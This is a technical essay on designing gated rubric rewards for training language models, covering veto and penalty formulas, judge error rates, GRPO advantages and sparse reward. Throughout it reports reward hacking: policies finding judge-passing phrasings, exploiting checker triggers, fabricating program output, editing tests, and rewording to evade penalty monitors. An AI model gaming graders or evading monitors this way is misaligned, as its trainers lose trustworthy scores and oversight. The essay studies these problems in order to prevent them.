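The rubric grader might be unable to detect that a model made a booking through a hidden interface. It receives the model's final response, the files it made and the changes in the site's records, and those records can be the same as if the model had clicked through the pages. Yang and colleagues compared the rubric grader with human graders on 30 runs and got similar average scores, 84.2% and 83.6%. They report no such comparison for the hack grader, although a run it wrongly flags loses its whole score.

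The table below applies each rule to the six flight answers. Only the essential-criteria mask counts half marks, so the mixed answer fails on arrival time under every other rule. The last row assumes the rubric score is a plain weighted sum.

| Scoring rule | No baggage | Afternoon | Mixed | Boastful | Empty | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
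| Product rule, gates on the two essential criteria | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Product rule, gate on self-praise (Li and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Essential-criteria mask (Yu and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| Pitfall veto (Tian and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing (He and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordered gates, threshold 1 (OpenEnv) | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
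| Hack grader (Yang and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

### What the gate covers

The two product-rule rows use the same arithmetic but give opposite results for the afternoon and boastful answers, only because the designer gated different criteria in each.

Designers can gate on format, in addition to using hurdles on the user's goal and vetoes on known tricks. Format gates, like the one against repetition loops, are easier to apply because they don't require judging whether the content is right.

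A gate can also cover how the model worked. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to change large software projects and gives zero if, for example, the agent has edited the project's own tests. The gates carry no weight in the score, so an agent earns no points for leaving the tests alone. A task enters the benchmark only if an untouched copy of the project scores exactly zero on it.

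### Who checks it

Code can completely check some gates, such as whether a file changed or a program compiles, and a persuasive answer can't alter the result. Vrdoljak and colleagues limit language-model judges to 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight because they are concerned about bias and reliability.

Even a check run by code can give the wrong result if it reads the wrong text. For example, an agent might write that it has consulted a skill without opening the file. Han and colleagues therefore match their text patterns against the structured record of tool calls, which doesn't include the agent's own account of its work. When they need a judge, they ask it for a yes-or-no answer about one item twice, and settle any disagreement with another round.

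Code and a judge can also grade the same criterion. In *Bank-World*, a failed code check overrides the judge. All 25 criteria about required actions are mandatory and have such a check. Yu and colleagues have a language model extract a value from the answer, then use code to compare it with the target. For the Lisbon flight, the model would extract "3 p.m." and the code would compare it with noon. They withhold the target from the model because it might copy the target instead of extracting the value in the answer.

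Judges sometimes return nothing, so a gate needs a default. In *V-Rubrics*, a call to the judge that still fails after three retries doesn't count as a confirmed pitfall, so it can't trigger the veto and the answer keeps its credit. When the rubric is scored as a single sum, a failed call on a positive criterion counts as 0 for that criterion.

### What failure does to the score

A zero is the harshest common outcome, and Vrdoljak and colleagues reserve it for conditions that a project's maintainer would never trade for anything else. For other essential properties they use "blockers", which cap the score. With *S* as the weighted sum and *κ* as the cap, for example 0.60:

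$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If missing the arrival time capped the score at 0.60, the afternoon answer would drop from 0.8 to 0.6, while a worse answer already at 0.4 would stay there. The cap preserves differences among weak answers, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer with the right flight scores higher than one with the wrong flight. An answer with the right flight and date but no fare or baggage allowance, and a boast at the end, scores 0.4. That is below the capped afternoon answer, whereas a hurdle would rank it above.

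*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, applies an even narrower penalty. Its rubric has several dimensions, and breaking a strict rule gives a penalty score only to that rule's dimension. Good scores on other dimensions can still offset the penalty, so the rule works more like a heavily weighted criterion than a gate.

Exclusion removes a run or a criterion from the calculation. Besides the gate on opening the skill, Han and colleagues use "evaluability gates", which carry no weight and decide only whether a run is well formed enough to score. *Bank-World* excludes single criteria, dropping a requirement from both the numerator and the denominator if the task depends on an event that never reached the agent.

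If three runs score 0.8 and a fourth crashes, the average is 0.6 if the evaluator counts the crash as zero and 0.8 if the evaluator excludes it. Exclusion is fairer when the test equipment caused the crash. When the agent can cause a crash, exclusion rewards it for crashing on tasks it would have failed.

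## Why should a zero score deter gaming, and when does the argument fail?

The argument for gates is that training favours the kind of answer that earns the most reward on average, and a gate gives zero to any answer that uses a forbidden trick. Under compensatory scoring, the same answer would lose only the points for that criterion and could make them up on others.

The argument that a zero score deters gaming doesn't require the model to think about the risk of getting caught, though the word "deter" suggests it does. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour "incentivized" when the training signal makes it more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

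The first premise has good theoretical support. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a competition between kinds of answer. Kinds with above-average reward become more common and the others die out, which they compare to natural selection. Li and colleagues analyse a simpler, idealised update, in which the probability of an answer *y* changes at each step according to

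$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *η* is the step size. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers use a trick and score 0.9, while the rest are honest and score 0.6. With *η* = 1, the trick's share grows to 17% after ten updates and 80% after twenty. If a gate cut the average reward for the trick to 0.18, its share would instead fall to about 0.02% after ten updates.

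The second premise depends on the weights. The only pitfall in Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric is worth 0.9 of 5.3 points, or 0.17 of the score, so a trick that triggers it but gains 0.3 elsewhere still raises the score. Li and colleagues make the same argument for their vetoes. But a veto makes gaming "categorically" unprofitable only if the judge catches every violation, which no language-model judge does.

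### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a gaming answer has a rubric score of *h* and passes the gate with probability *q*. An honest answer has a rubric score of *s*, and the judge wrongly fails it with probability *f*. Their average rewards are *qh* and (1 − *f*)*s*, so gaming does not pay when

$$q\,h < (1-f)\,s$$

This derivation is original, although economists have used similar reasoning about crime for decades. With *h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, gaming has a lower expected score than honest work as long as *q* is below about 0.63, so even a judge that missed the trick six times out of ten would be good enough. Without the gate, gaming would score 0.9 and honest work 0.6.

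Agarwal and colleagues give the closest published version. They consider a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that checks some of the answers, and define the solver's deterrence margin as

$$I = p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

*p* is the probability of an audit, *r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>M</sub>* is what the solver loses if the audit finds misbehaviour, and Ω is the extra gain from misbehaving. Misbehaving leaves the solver worse off on average when *I* is positive. For a gate, the probability of getting caught is 1 − *q*, the loss is the whole score *h*, and the gain is *h* − *s*. The margin *I* becomes *s* − *qh*, which gives the inequality above for a judge that never fails an honest answer. Agarwal and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment.

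In their model, the auditor is also in training and is penalized for each audit, so once the solver behaves well, auditing stops being worthwhile and the solver can gain from misbehaving again. They respond by adjusting the rewards throughout training, which cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. Most gates avoid this problem because a rubric judge normally checks every rollout and has no reward of its own that checking could reduce.

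If the two scores *h* and *s* are equal, the inequality reduces to 1 − *q* − *f* > 0, where the left side is known as Youden's index. Rad and colleagues study this case, where every answer that passes earns the same reward, and show that the sign of the index determines the direction of learning under GRPO. Wrong answers die out when the index is positive, though more slowly as grading errors increase, and take over when it is negative. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose with a positive index and fell with a negative one, as predicted. With *f* = 0.05, the index is positive for any *q* below 0.95. The limit for the gate is lower, at 0.63, because the gaming answer earns more than the honest one when it passes.

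The limit also depends on how well the policy can do the task. If only one honest attempt in five meets the gated requirement, honest work scores 0.2 × 0.57, or 0.11, on average, and gaming scores higher once *q* exceeds about 0.13. A gate therefore deters gaming least on the hardest prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, describes a related pattern in policies that can tamper with their own checkers. Some try to tamper, fail and give up, then succeed later, most readily when honest reward is scarce.

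GRPO also shifts the limit, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 games the rubric, while the other 15 are honest and all score 0.6. After normalisation, the gaming rollout's advantage is about +3.9 if it passes and −3.9 if it fails. Its exact score makes no difference as long as it is above 0.6. Training then favours gaming on average when *q* is above one half, or about 0.53 if the judge wrongly fails 5% of the honest rollouts. Honest scores vary in practice, so *h* and *s* still have some effect. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division, so the limit of 0.63 applies directly.

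### The variant that gets through

A trick can take many forms, and the judge may catch some more often than others. For example, an answer can praise itself in the first line or the last, bluntly or in the voice of a satisfied user. The *q* that matters is the highest pass rate among the versions the policy can find. Suppose nine versions pass the gate 10% of the time and a tenth passes 90% of the time. The average pass rate is 18%, well below the break-even rate of 0.63. But the tenth version earns 0.81 on average, against 0.57 for an honest answer, so training makes it more common while the other nine disappear.

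This makes the kind of error more important than its average rate. If the judge's mistakes are random, every version has the same chance of passing, so there is no weakness for the model to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for models trained on programming tasks with errors added to the test results. The highest average reward was 0.892 with false passes and false fails both at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%. That loss is small for so many errors, though most settings had only one run.

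Repeating a check also helps if the errors are random. At *q* = 0.7, one check does not deter gaming. With two independent checks, gaming succeeds 49% of the time and averages 0.44, compared with 0.54 for the honest answer. But a judge that passes an answer because of a particular phrase will probably pass it again. Different judges also often share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

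Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show that a checker's errors can do more harm when a policy can learn to trigger them. They trained models on sums with several decimal numbers and altered the checker to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the program's output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly added it to proper working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors only slowed training.

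The initial error rate predicted these results poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Egashira and colleagues then limited it to near misses on one side. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers, yet the policies ended up worse, probably because the one-sided errors taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

A policy can only exploit a trick it produces at least occasionally. In Rad and colleagues' model, training can't create a kind of answer whose initial probability is zero. Egashira and colleagues found that a phrase's effect depended largely on how often it appeared at the start of training and how good the answers containing it were. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear before they could do damage. Gupta and Joshi mention one trigger that worked only half the time and was never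 exploited, which fits the claim that a fallible check can deter gaming. They also cite an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies never exploited two of the biases and took between 68 and 478 training steps to begin exploiting the other six, so a short training run can make a gate look safer than it is.

The best trick also depends on the grader. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies against two reward models, neither of which could check facts. Policies trained against one invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests, while those trained against the other often avoided factual questions by explaining how to look up the answer. An estimate of *q* from one grader may therefore be of little use for another.

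Some policies may learn where a rule starts to apply. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues checked an answer whenever two reward models disagreed about it by more than a set amount. They found 3.7% more answers just below that threshold than a smooth distribution would predict, and almost no excess when they checked answers at random. The evidence is weak, since the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. But a gate with a numerical threshold creates the same incentive to stay just on the safe side of it.

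### Tricks that break no gate

If a trick violates none of the gated criteria, the gate can't deter it. An answer padded with irrelevant advice can meet the user's main goal and pass the hurdle, just as laptops that were too slow for the game passed the price hurdle in the AI Consumer Index. In the inequality, *q* is then 1, so the gaming answer still earns 0.9. False fails lower the honest answer's average from 0.6 to 0.57, so the gate makes gaming slightly more attractive.

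A judge may also wrongly fail some of the gaming answers. If it does so at the same 5% rate, *q* is 0.95, so gaming scores 0.855 and the honest answer scores 0.57. Gaming then scores 1.5 times as much as honesty, the same ratio as without a gate.

A more accurate judge doesn't prevent gaming that exploits gaps in the rubric, because the judge is already applying the rubric correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with a strong training judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric had no gate, but adding one would have changed little unless it covered the faults the rubric left out, such as irrelevance and factual imprecision.

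The opposite problem arises when a gate forbids something that honest answers do. Li and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly written constraint, and they audited their judge's decisions about which answers had gamed a criterion. Two stronger models both rejected 4.3% of those decisions, rising to 17.6% when the judge had no reference answer. Suppose gaming answers earn 0.9 and honest ones 0.6, and a mistaken veto gives zero to 60% of the gaming answers and 70% of the honest ones. Gaming then averages 0.36 and honest work 0.18, so the veto has raised the reward for gaming from 1.5 times the honest reward to twice it.

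### Subtracting a penalty instead

A designer can also keep the sum and subtract a penalty *P* whenever the judge finds a violation. A gaming answer then averages *h* − (1 − *q*)*P* and an honest one averages *s* − *fP*. Gaming does not pay when

$$P > \frac{h-s}{(1-q)-f}$$

provided that the denominator is positive, meaning that the judge fails gaming answers more often than honest ones. If it is negative, as with the mistaken veto above, a larger penalty only makes gaming more attractive. The denominator is Youden's index again.

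In the same example, the penalty must exceed 0.4 if the judge has *q* = 0.2. The table shows how this threshold changes as the judge misses more gaming answers.

| Chance that gaming passes (*q*) | Gaming answer with a gate | Honest answer with a gate | Penalty needed without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 6.00 |
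| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57 | none is enough |

At 0.7 and 0.9, the gate no longer deters gaming, but a large enough penalty still does, because it can push the score below zero while a gate can only reduce it to zero.

That difference disappears if the formula clips negative scores, meaning it raises them to zero, as *Bank-World*'s does. A penalty of 1.2 would take the gaming answer from 0.9 to −0.3, but clipping raises it to 0. Once the penalty reaches the highest possible score, it works as a gate, and any further increase has no effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* clips the standard weighted sum to between 0 and 1, so a forbidden behaviour would reduce any answer's score to 0 if its negative weight were as large as all the positive weights combined.

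The main advantage of a gate is that nobody has to choose *P*. The right penalty depends on how many points the trick and honest work each earn, and on how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Designers rarely know these numbers, and they change during training. A gate works like a penalty equal to the answer's score, so it takes 0.9 from a gaming answer and only 0.6 from an honest one that the judge fails by mistake. If the policy learns to earn more points with a trick, the penalty grows by the same amount. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar point about fixed deductions, which a policy can offset "by adding more" to the answer.

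Larger penalties can deter more cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model that had learned to cheat on a number puzzle received a flat penalty whenever a check detected cheating. Raising the penalty reduced cheating even on programming tasks outside the training data, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

*hacktrace* (2026) describes a similar experiment with coding problems, where the reward is

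$$R - \lambda\,\psi$$

*R* is 1 if the program passes the visible tests, *ψ* is a monitor's score for cheating between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Only strong penalties suppressed the shortcuts, and the break-even formula may explain why. After long training with *λ* = 1, about 21% of attempts were honest passes, so an honest attempt earned about 0.21 on average. A cheat that always passes the tests, but that a perfect monitor always catches, earns 1 − *λ*, so *λ* must exceed about 0.79 for an honest attempt to earn more. At *λ* = 1, the caught cheat earns zero, as it would under a gate.

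The monitor mattered as much as the strength of the penalty. In the same long runs, the *hacktrace* monitor reduced cheating to zero, while a penalty based on the model's own reports left it at 50.9%. The policy evaded another penalty, which relied on the words in the answer, by changing its wording.

A trainer can also adjust the penalty automatically. One method in *IR³* (2026) sets a ceiling on measured reward hacking and raises the penalty whenever the measurement exceeds it. The trainer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, but if the policy switches to a form of hacking that the detector misses, the measured rate falls and so does the penalty.

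Very large penalties also lower the scores of honest answers. At *q* = 0.9, the required penalty of 6 brings the honest answer's average down to 0.3, because each false fail subtracts six points. Beyond a penalty of 12, an honest answer would be worth less on average than an empty one that scores zero. A gate can't push the honest average below zero.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a rare, severe penalty works as well as a frequent, mild one, as the formula implies. They audited a random share of answers, replacing the ordinary reward with a more reliable one and fining answers whose original reward was too high. They varied the audit probability and the fine rate but kept their product the same. With a 2% chance of an audit and a fine rate of 50, other models preferred the trained policy's answers over the starting model's answers 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without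 audits. With a 20% chance and a rate of 5, the figure was 71.4%.

Wang and colleagues give part of the explanation as the size of the rare fines, which were so large that a few answers dominated each training update. Frequent audits also put more reliable rewards into training, but a run with 5% audits and no fines reached only 68.0%, so the researchers attribute most of the improvement to deterrence. The experiments used small models, with learned reward models instead of rubrics. Still, the result suggests that the large penalties in the lower half of the table would work less well than the formula predicts.

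GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of a larger penalty. Wang and colleagues didn't do this. In the earlier group with one gaming rollout and 15 identical honest ones, the gaming rollout gets −3.9 when the judge catches it, whether the penalty is 0.4 or 4. Training still reinforces gaming on average if it passes more than half the time. While a trick is still rare, a larger penalty under GRPO therefore can't make up for a judge that misses it too often.

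## What do gates cost in fairness and training signal?

A gate gives zero to every answer the judge fails, including good answers failed by mistake. Each extra gate adds another chance of this mistake. If every gate wrongly fails a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, the answer passes one gate 95% of the time, all of five gates 77% of the time and all of ten gates 60% of the time. Under compensatory scoring, the same error rate on ten equally weighted criteria would lower a perfect answer's average score only to 0.95. For 95% of good answers to pass ten gates, each gate's false-fail rate would have to be about 0.5%.

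Judges' errors aren't fully independent. Some fall on the same answers, so a few less answers are misgraded than if the errors were independent. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that graded 95.0% of single criteria correctly but only 87.3% of whole answers, with about three criteria per answer. Independent errors would have given about 85%. Before that training, the judge got 71.7% of criteria and 51.9% of answers right, compared with about 35% of answers if errors were independent. These figures count false passes as well as false fails, and only some of the criteria were gates, so the share of good answers that would have lost their whole score is smaller than the share misgraded.

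Uneven errors are a bigger problem for a benchmark. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of one model's good answers at each gate and 8% of another's, perhaps because the second model words things unusually. With one gate, the second model loses 6 points more than the first. With five gates, 90% of the first model's good answers pass, compared with 66% of the second's. The AI Consumer Index attributes the spread between its runs partly to its hurdles. Random variation like that averages out over thousands of answers, but this bias does not.

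### Exams that require a pass in every part

In conjunctive scoring, the opposite of compensatory scoring, a candidate has to pass every part. Some tests combine the two. In a clinical test for health workers in Nigeria, described in *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and 80% of the others. Each critical step was in effect a hurdle, though trainees who failed got remedial help and another attempt. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that healthcare educators often believe strongly in requiring a pass on every paper, while psychometric analysis tends to find compensatory scoring more reliable.

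Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, measured the difference by simulation. She based the simulated students on three cohorts of first-year psychology students in Rotterdam and gave each simulated student 8 or 12 tests, graded from 1 to 10. She varied the tests' reliability, the correlation between them and the number of resits. Because she knew each simulated student's true ability, she could count how many wrongly passed and how many wrongly failed.

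| Pass rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| Average of 5.5, at least 4 on every test | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| 5.5 on every test | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
| 6.5 on every test | 42% | 7% | 10% |

The 62% applies to few students. Students count as qualified if their true scores satisfy the rule in question, and the published error rates imply that only about 7% have a true average below 5.5. Roughly 70% have a true score below 5.5 on at least one test. At 6.5, the conjunctive rule makes fewer mistakes overall because hardly anyone qualifies, but it still fails 42% of those who do. Yocarini advises less compensation in advanced, specialised courses, where passing an unqualified student matters more.

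In *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, Douglas found that the effect of adding tests depends on the rule used to combine them. The conjunctive rules failed more qualified students as tests were added. The compensatory rule did consistently well in almost all conditions.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, applied Douglas's method to 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three exams. They estimated that 3.5% of the competent students failed at least one exam, compared with at most 2% for any single exam. Requiring all three also lowered the estimated share of unqualified students who passed from about a third to 17%. But only 36% of the students who failed were unqualified, because unqualified students made up just 2.3% of the group.

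When a model nearly always meets a gate's requirement, most of the gate's zeros can go to good answers. If 98% of answers meet the requirement, and the judge catches every real failure but wrongly fails 5% of the good answers, only 29% of the zeros are deserved. That share shrinks as the policy improves, so a gate that gave mostly correct zeros early in training can later give mostly wrong ones.

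The Heidelberg students could resit each exam twice. With resits, Möltner and colleagues estimated that only 0.2% of competent students would ultimately fail, but that 53% of unqualified students would pass. The equivalent for a rubric is asking the judge up to three times and accepting a single pass. If the errors were independent, a 5% false-fail rate would drop to nearly zero, but a trick that passes a single judgment 30% of the time would pass 66% of the time.

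The pass rate can depend heavily on how many parts a candidate has to pass. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports on 13 trainee surgeons who took a test with eight stations. Nine passed on their total score alone, and nine still passed when they also had to pass half the stations, but only one passed all eight.

These results have limits as a guide for rubric designers. As Yocarini recounts, Lord showed in 1962 that a conjunctive rule is not the best rule for imperfect test scores, even when the examiner wants candidates who are truly competent in every part. One reason is that abilities are usually correlated, so a very high mark in one subject is some evidence that a near miss in another was bad luck. Training a model against a rubric can remove that correlation. The Lisbon answer with every minor detail and the wrong flight has high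 marks on the minor criteria because they are easier to earn, so those marks are not evidence that the judge misread the arrival time. Yocarini's simulations also assume that students behave the same way under every rule, whereas a policy in training adapts to the rule it is graded by.

### A legal rubric that was too strict

In *LEGALSCOPE*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to correct their own rubric because it punished omissions too harshly. In part of their benchmark, models argue one side of a legal issue taken from real Chinese judgments. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 4 on how relevant its citations are, how well it keeps to the facts and the assigned side, and how valid its argument is.

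The initial checklist was too generous, with 80% of the marks at 3 or 4. The team then regraded strictly, and the average fell from 77.3 to 58.0 out of 100. A practising lawyer had also marked 200 answers, giving them an average of 75.5, compared with 56.3 under the strict rubric. Strict grading sometimes treated "ordinary omissions" like a failure to respond.

The final rubric removed what the team calls "unnecessary global caps", so that failing on one dimension lowered the marks for the others less. An answer that cites no legal authority still gets 0 for citations but can earn limited credit for its analysis. An answer that argues for the wrong side still gets 0 for following the task, but can now earn up to 2 for its argument instead of 0. If its citations were perfect and its argument would otherwise earn 4, it would score 50 out of 100, compared with 33 if the argument got 0. The average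 score rose to 73.0, or 71.3 on the 200 shared answers.

The episode is good evidence that the strict version went too far, but weaker evidence that the final one is right. The discarded checklist had come closer to the lawyer's average, at 76.8, so a matching average proves little. On individual answers, the final scores correlated only weakly with the pooled marks of two lawyers (*r* = 0.31).

### When every rollout fails

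In training, a zero has a second cost, which follows from how GRPO turns rewards into updates. For a rollout with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* in a group of *G*, the advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the mean of the group's *G* rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation.

If all eight rollouts in a group fail the gate, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer just missed and another was gibberish.

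*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group when rewards are 0 or 1 and each rollout passes with probability *p*:

$$P = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term covers groups in which every rollout passes. It drops out under a hurdle, because passing answers can still earn different scores. The second term covers groups in which every rollout fails, and it is a problem early in training. With eight rollouts per group, every rollout fails in 66% of groups when the pass rate is 5%, and in 17% when it is 20%.

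Several gates can push a fairly capable policy into that range. The table assumes that the policy meets each gated requirement half the time, independently of the others, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

| Gates | Rollouts that pass all of them | Groups of eight with no pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 34% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 78% |

Failure rates this high occur in real runs. In a sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups initially had no successful rollout. The share fell as the policy improved, but more slowly under GRPO than under the paper's proposed method.

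These groups also weaken the update from the others. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the training loss is an average over the whole batch, so if half the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half as large. In its runs, about 40% of rollouts had zero advantage. Ending some rollouts early cut that share to 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as large. Raising the learning rate could also enlarge the update, but it wouldn't recover the computing time. In a 500-step run described in *Rubrics to Tokens*, generating answers took 77% of the GPU hours.

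### When one rollout passes

If exactly one of eight rollouts passes with a score *s* and the others get zero, the mean is *s*/8 and the population standard deviation is *s*√7/8. The advantage of the passing rollout is then

$$\frac{s - s/8}{s\sqrt7/8} = \sqrt7 \approx 2.65$$

The score cancels out, so an answer that barely passes the gate and earns 0.1 gets the same advantage as one that earns 1. Each of the seven failures gets an advantage of about −0.38.

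That is useful if the pass is real, but on hard prompts it often won't be. Suppose the policy truly meets the requirement 1% of the time and the judge has a 5% error rate in both directions. Then about 84% of passes are false, and a lone false pass still gets an advantage of 2.65. At a true success rate of 20%, only 17% of passes are false. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would at least give a low-scoring pass a smaller advantage.

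A false fail in a good group does similar damage in the other direction. In a group of eight rollouts that deserve 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, a rollout worth 0.8 should have an advantage of +0.26. If the judge wrongly fails it on an ordinary criterion worth a tenth of the score, its advantage becomes −0.63. If the judge wrongly fails it on a gate, its advantage becomes about −2.5. The zero from the gate also inflates the standard deviation, which reduces the best rollouts' advantage from +1.3 to about +0.8.

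### Does sparse reward hurt in practice?

Surge AI, a training-data company, found that in one of its environments for agents with long tasks, only 16.8% of training tasks gave any signal under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 82.7% when each criterion earned its own credit. The company sells the detailed rubrics that per-criterion credit requires, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Its post also gives no results for a model trained with the pass-or-fail reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lost signal would hurt performance.

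*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) applies the same approach to instructions with 10 to 40 criteria each. Its general formula has required criteria, bonuses and penalties, but no gates. In the instruction-following run, the reward was the share of criteria met, and the policy's pass rate on held-out criteria rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Training with an all-or-nothing reward would probably have stalled, because even a policy that met each criterion 90% of the time would meet all 19 criteria of a typical prompt only 14% of the time, if the criteria were independent.

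With shorter lists, all-or-nothing rewards have mostly done better than fractional ones in direct comparisons. *Rubrics to Tokens* describes a trade-off in which an all-or-nothing reward is sparse but a fractional one is ambiguous, because two answers that meet entirely different criteria can get the same score. In its tests on three small models, all-or-nothing training gave the better result in 15 of 21 comparisons across four benchmarks. The gap was widest for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 66.8% on one benchmark after all-or-nothing training and 56.9% after fractional training, but the fractional run had become unstable. He and colleagues also got their best results on AdvancedIF with the all-or-nothing reward.

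The models' starting ability probably explains much of the difference. Before training, the Llama model satisfied every constraint on 71% of prompts in the easiest of these benchmarks and 22% in the hardest. If the training prompts were about as difficult, even a 22% pass rate would leave only 14% of eight-rollout groups without a pass. Sparse reward is a serious problem at lower pass rates, but these experiments provide little evidence about that range.

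### Keeping a signal

The easiest remedy is to choose prompts that the policy sometimes gets right. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when prompts have pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure, and it gives these prompts the full GRPO update. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two methods that work during training. DAPO replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, and GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them.

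Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the untrained model and kept the prompt only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion, the kind they used as a gate. This cut one dataset from 38,870 prompts to 9,551 and its average starting reward from 0.82 to 0.42. The rule removes prompts that are too easy, but it keeps those on which all eight answers fail. An upper limit on failures would remove those too, along with many of the prompts on which most passes are false, but the policy would then not train on the hardest tasks until it had improved on others.

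Larger groups also help. At a pass rate of 5%, the share of groups without a pass falls from 66% with eight rollouts to 44% with 16 and 19% with 32, but each doubling also doubles the compute needed to generate answers. The advantage of a lone pass also grows, to about 5.6 in a group of 32, so a false pass does more harm.

Another approach gives failed answers some credit. *RLVP* (2026) illustrates it with four attempts to fix the same bug. All four fail the hidden test, so a reward based on the test alone would teach the policy nothing. The method adds a bonus for steps that software can verify, such as running the tests, and a penalty for destructive commands or edits to the test files, so the four attempts get different rewards. The extra reward helps only where the policy can reach the rewarded steps.

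Partial credit can bring back the problem that the gate was meant to solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes an agent that can collect rewards for filling in a form and reaching the review page without submitting the form. It suggests a gate that rewards those steps only if the agent completes the task. But the guide warns that a hard gate is right only once the model sometimes succeeds, and "wrong at cold start", when it almost never does.

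Keeping the partial credit small doesn't resolve this under GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts wrongly recommend an afternoon flight to Lisbon, and seven get 0.04 for their minor details while one gets 0.08. The most detailed wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer. A cap such as Vrdoljak and colleagues' blocker has the same effect in a group with no correct answer. Credit for steps towards the goal, such as searching for flights before noon, is safer than credit for mentioning the baggage allowance.

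*Rubrics to Tokens* offers a way to learn from failures while keeping an all-or-nothing reward. A second model predicts which words in an answer made it meet or miss each criterion, and training adjusts those words separately. The adjustment compares words within a single answer, so it can supply a signal even if every answer in the group fails. Adding it to the all-or-nothing reward raised scores on the MulDimIF benchmark by about 2 points for each of the three models and increased computing time by 8.5%.

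Using only one or two gates, as the AI Consumer Index does, limits both false fails and empty groups. Allowing a near miss, as Yu and colleagues' mask does, also helps.

A designer who needs many gates can introduce them in stages. *Planner-R1* (2025) trains planning agents first with credit for each constraint they satisfy, then for each whole category of constraints, and finally only for plans that satisfy everything. *RuCL* (2026) adds hard criteria after easy ones, on the theory that rare rewards for hard criteria add mostly noise at first. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds one criterion at a time, gives the newest half the total weight, and scores each rollout by how often it beats the others on that criterion. This comparison can distinguish between answers that would all fail a gate. Only *Planner-R1* ends with a strict pass-or-fail reward, so the other two are better evidence for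 gradual training than for gradual gating.

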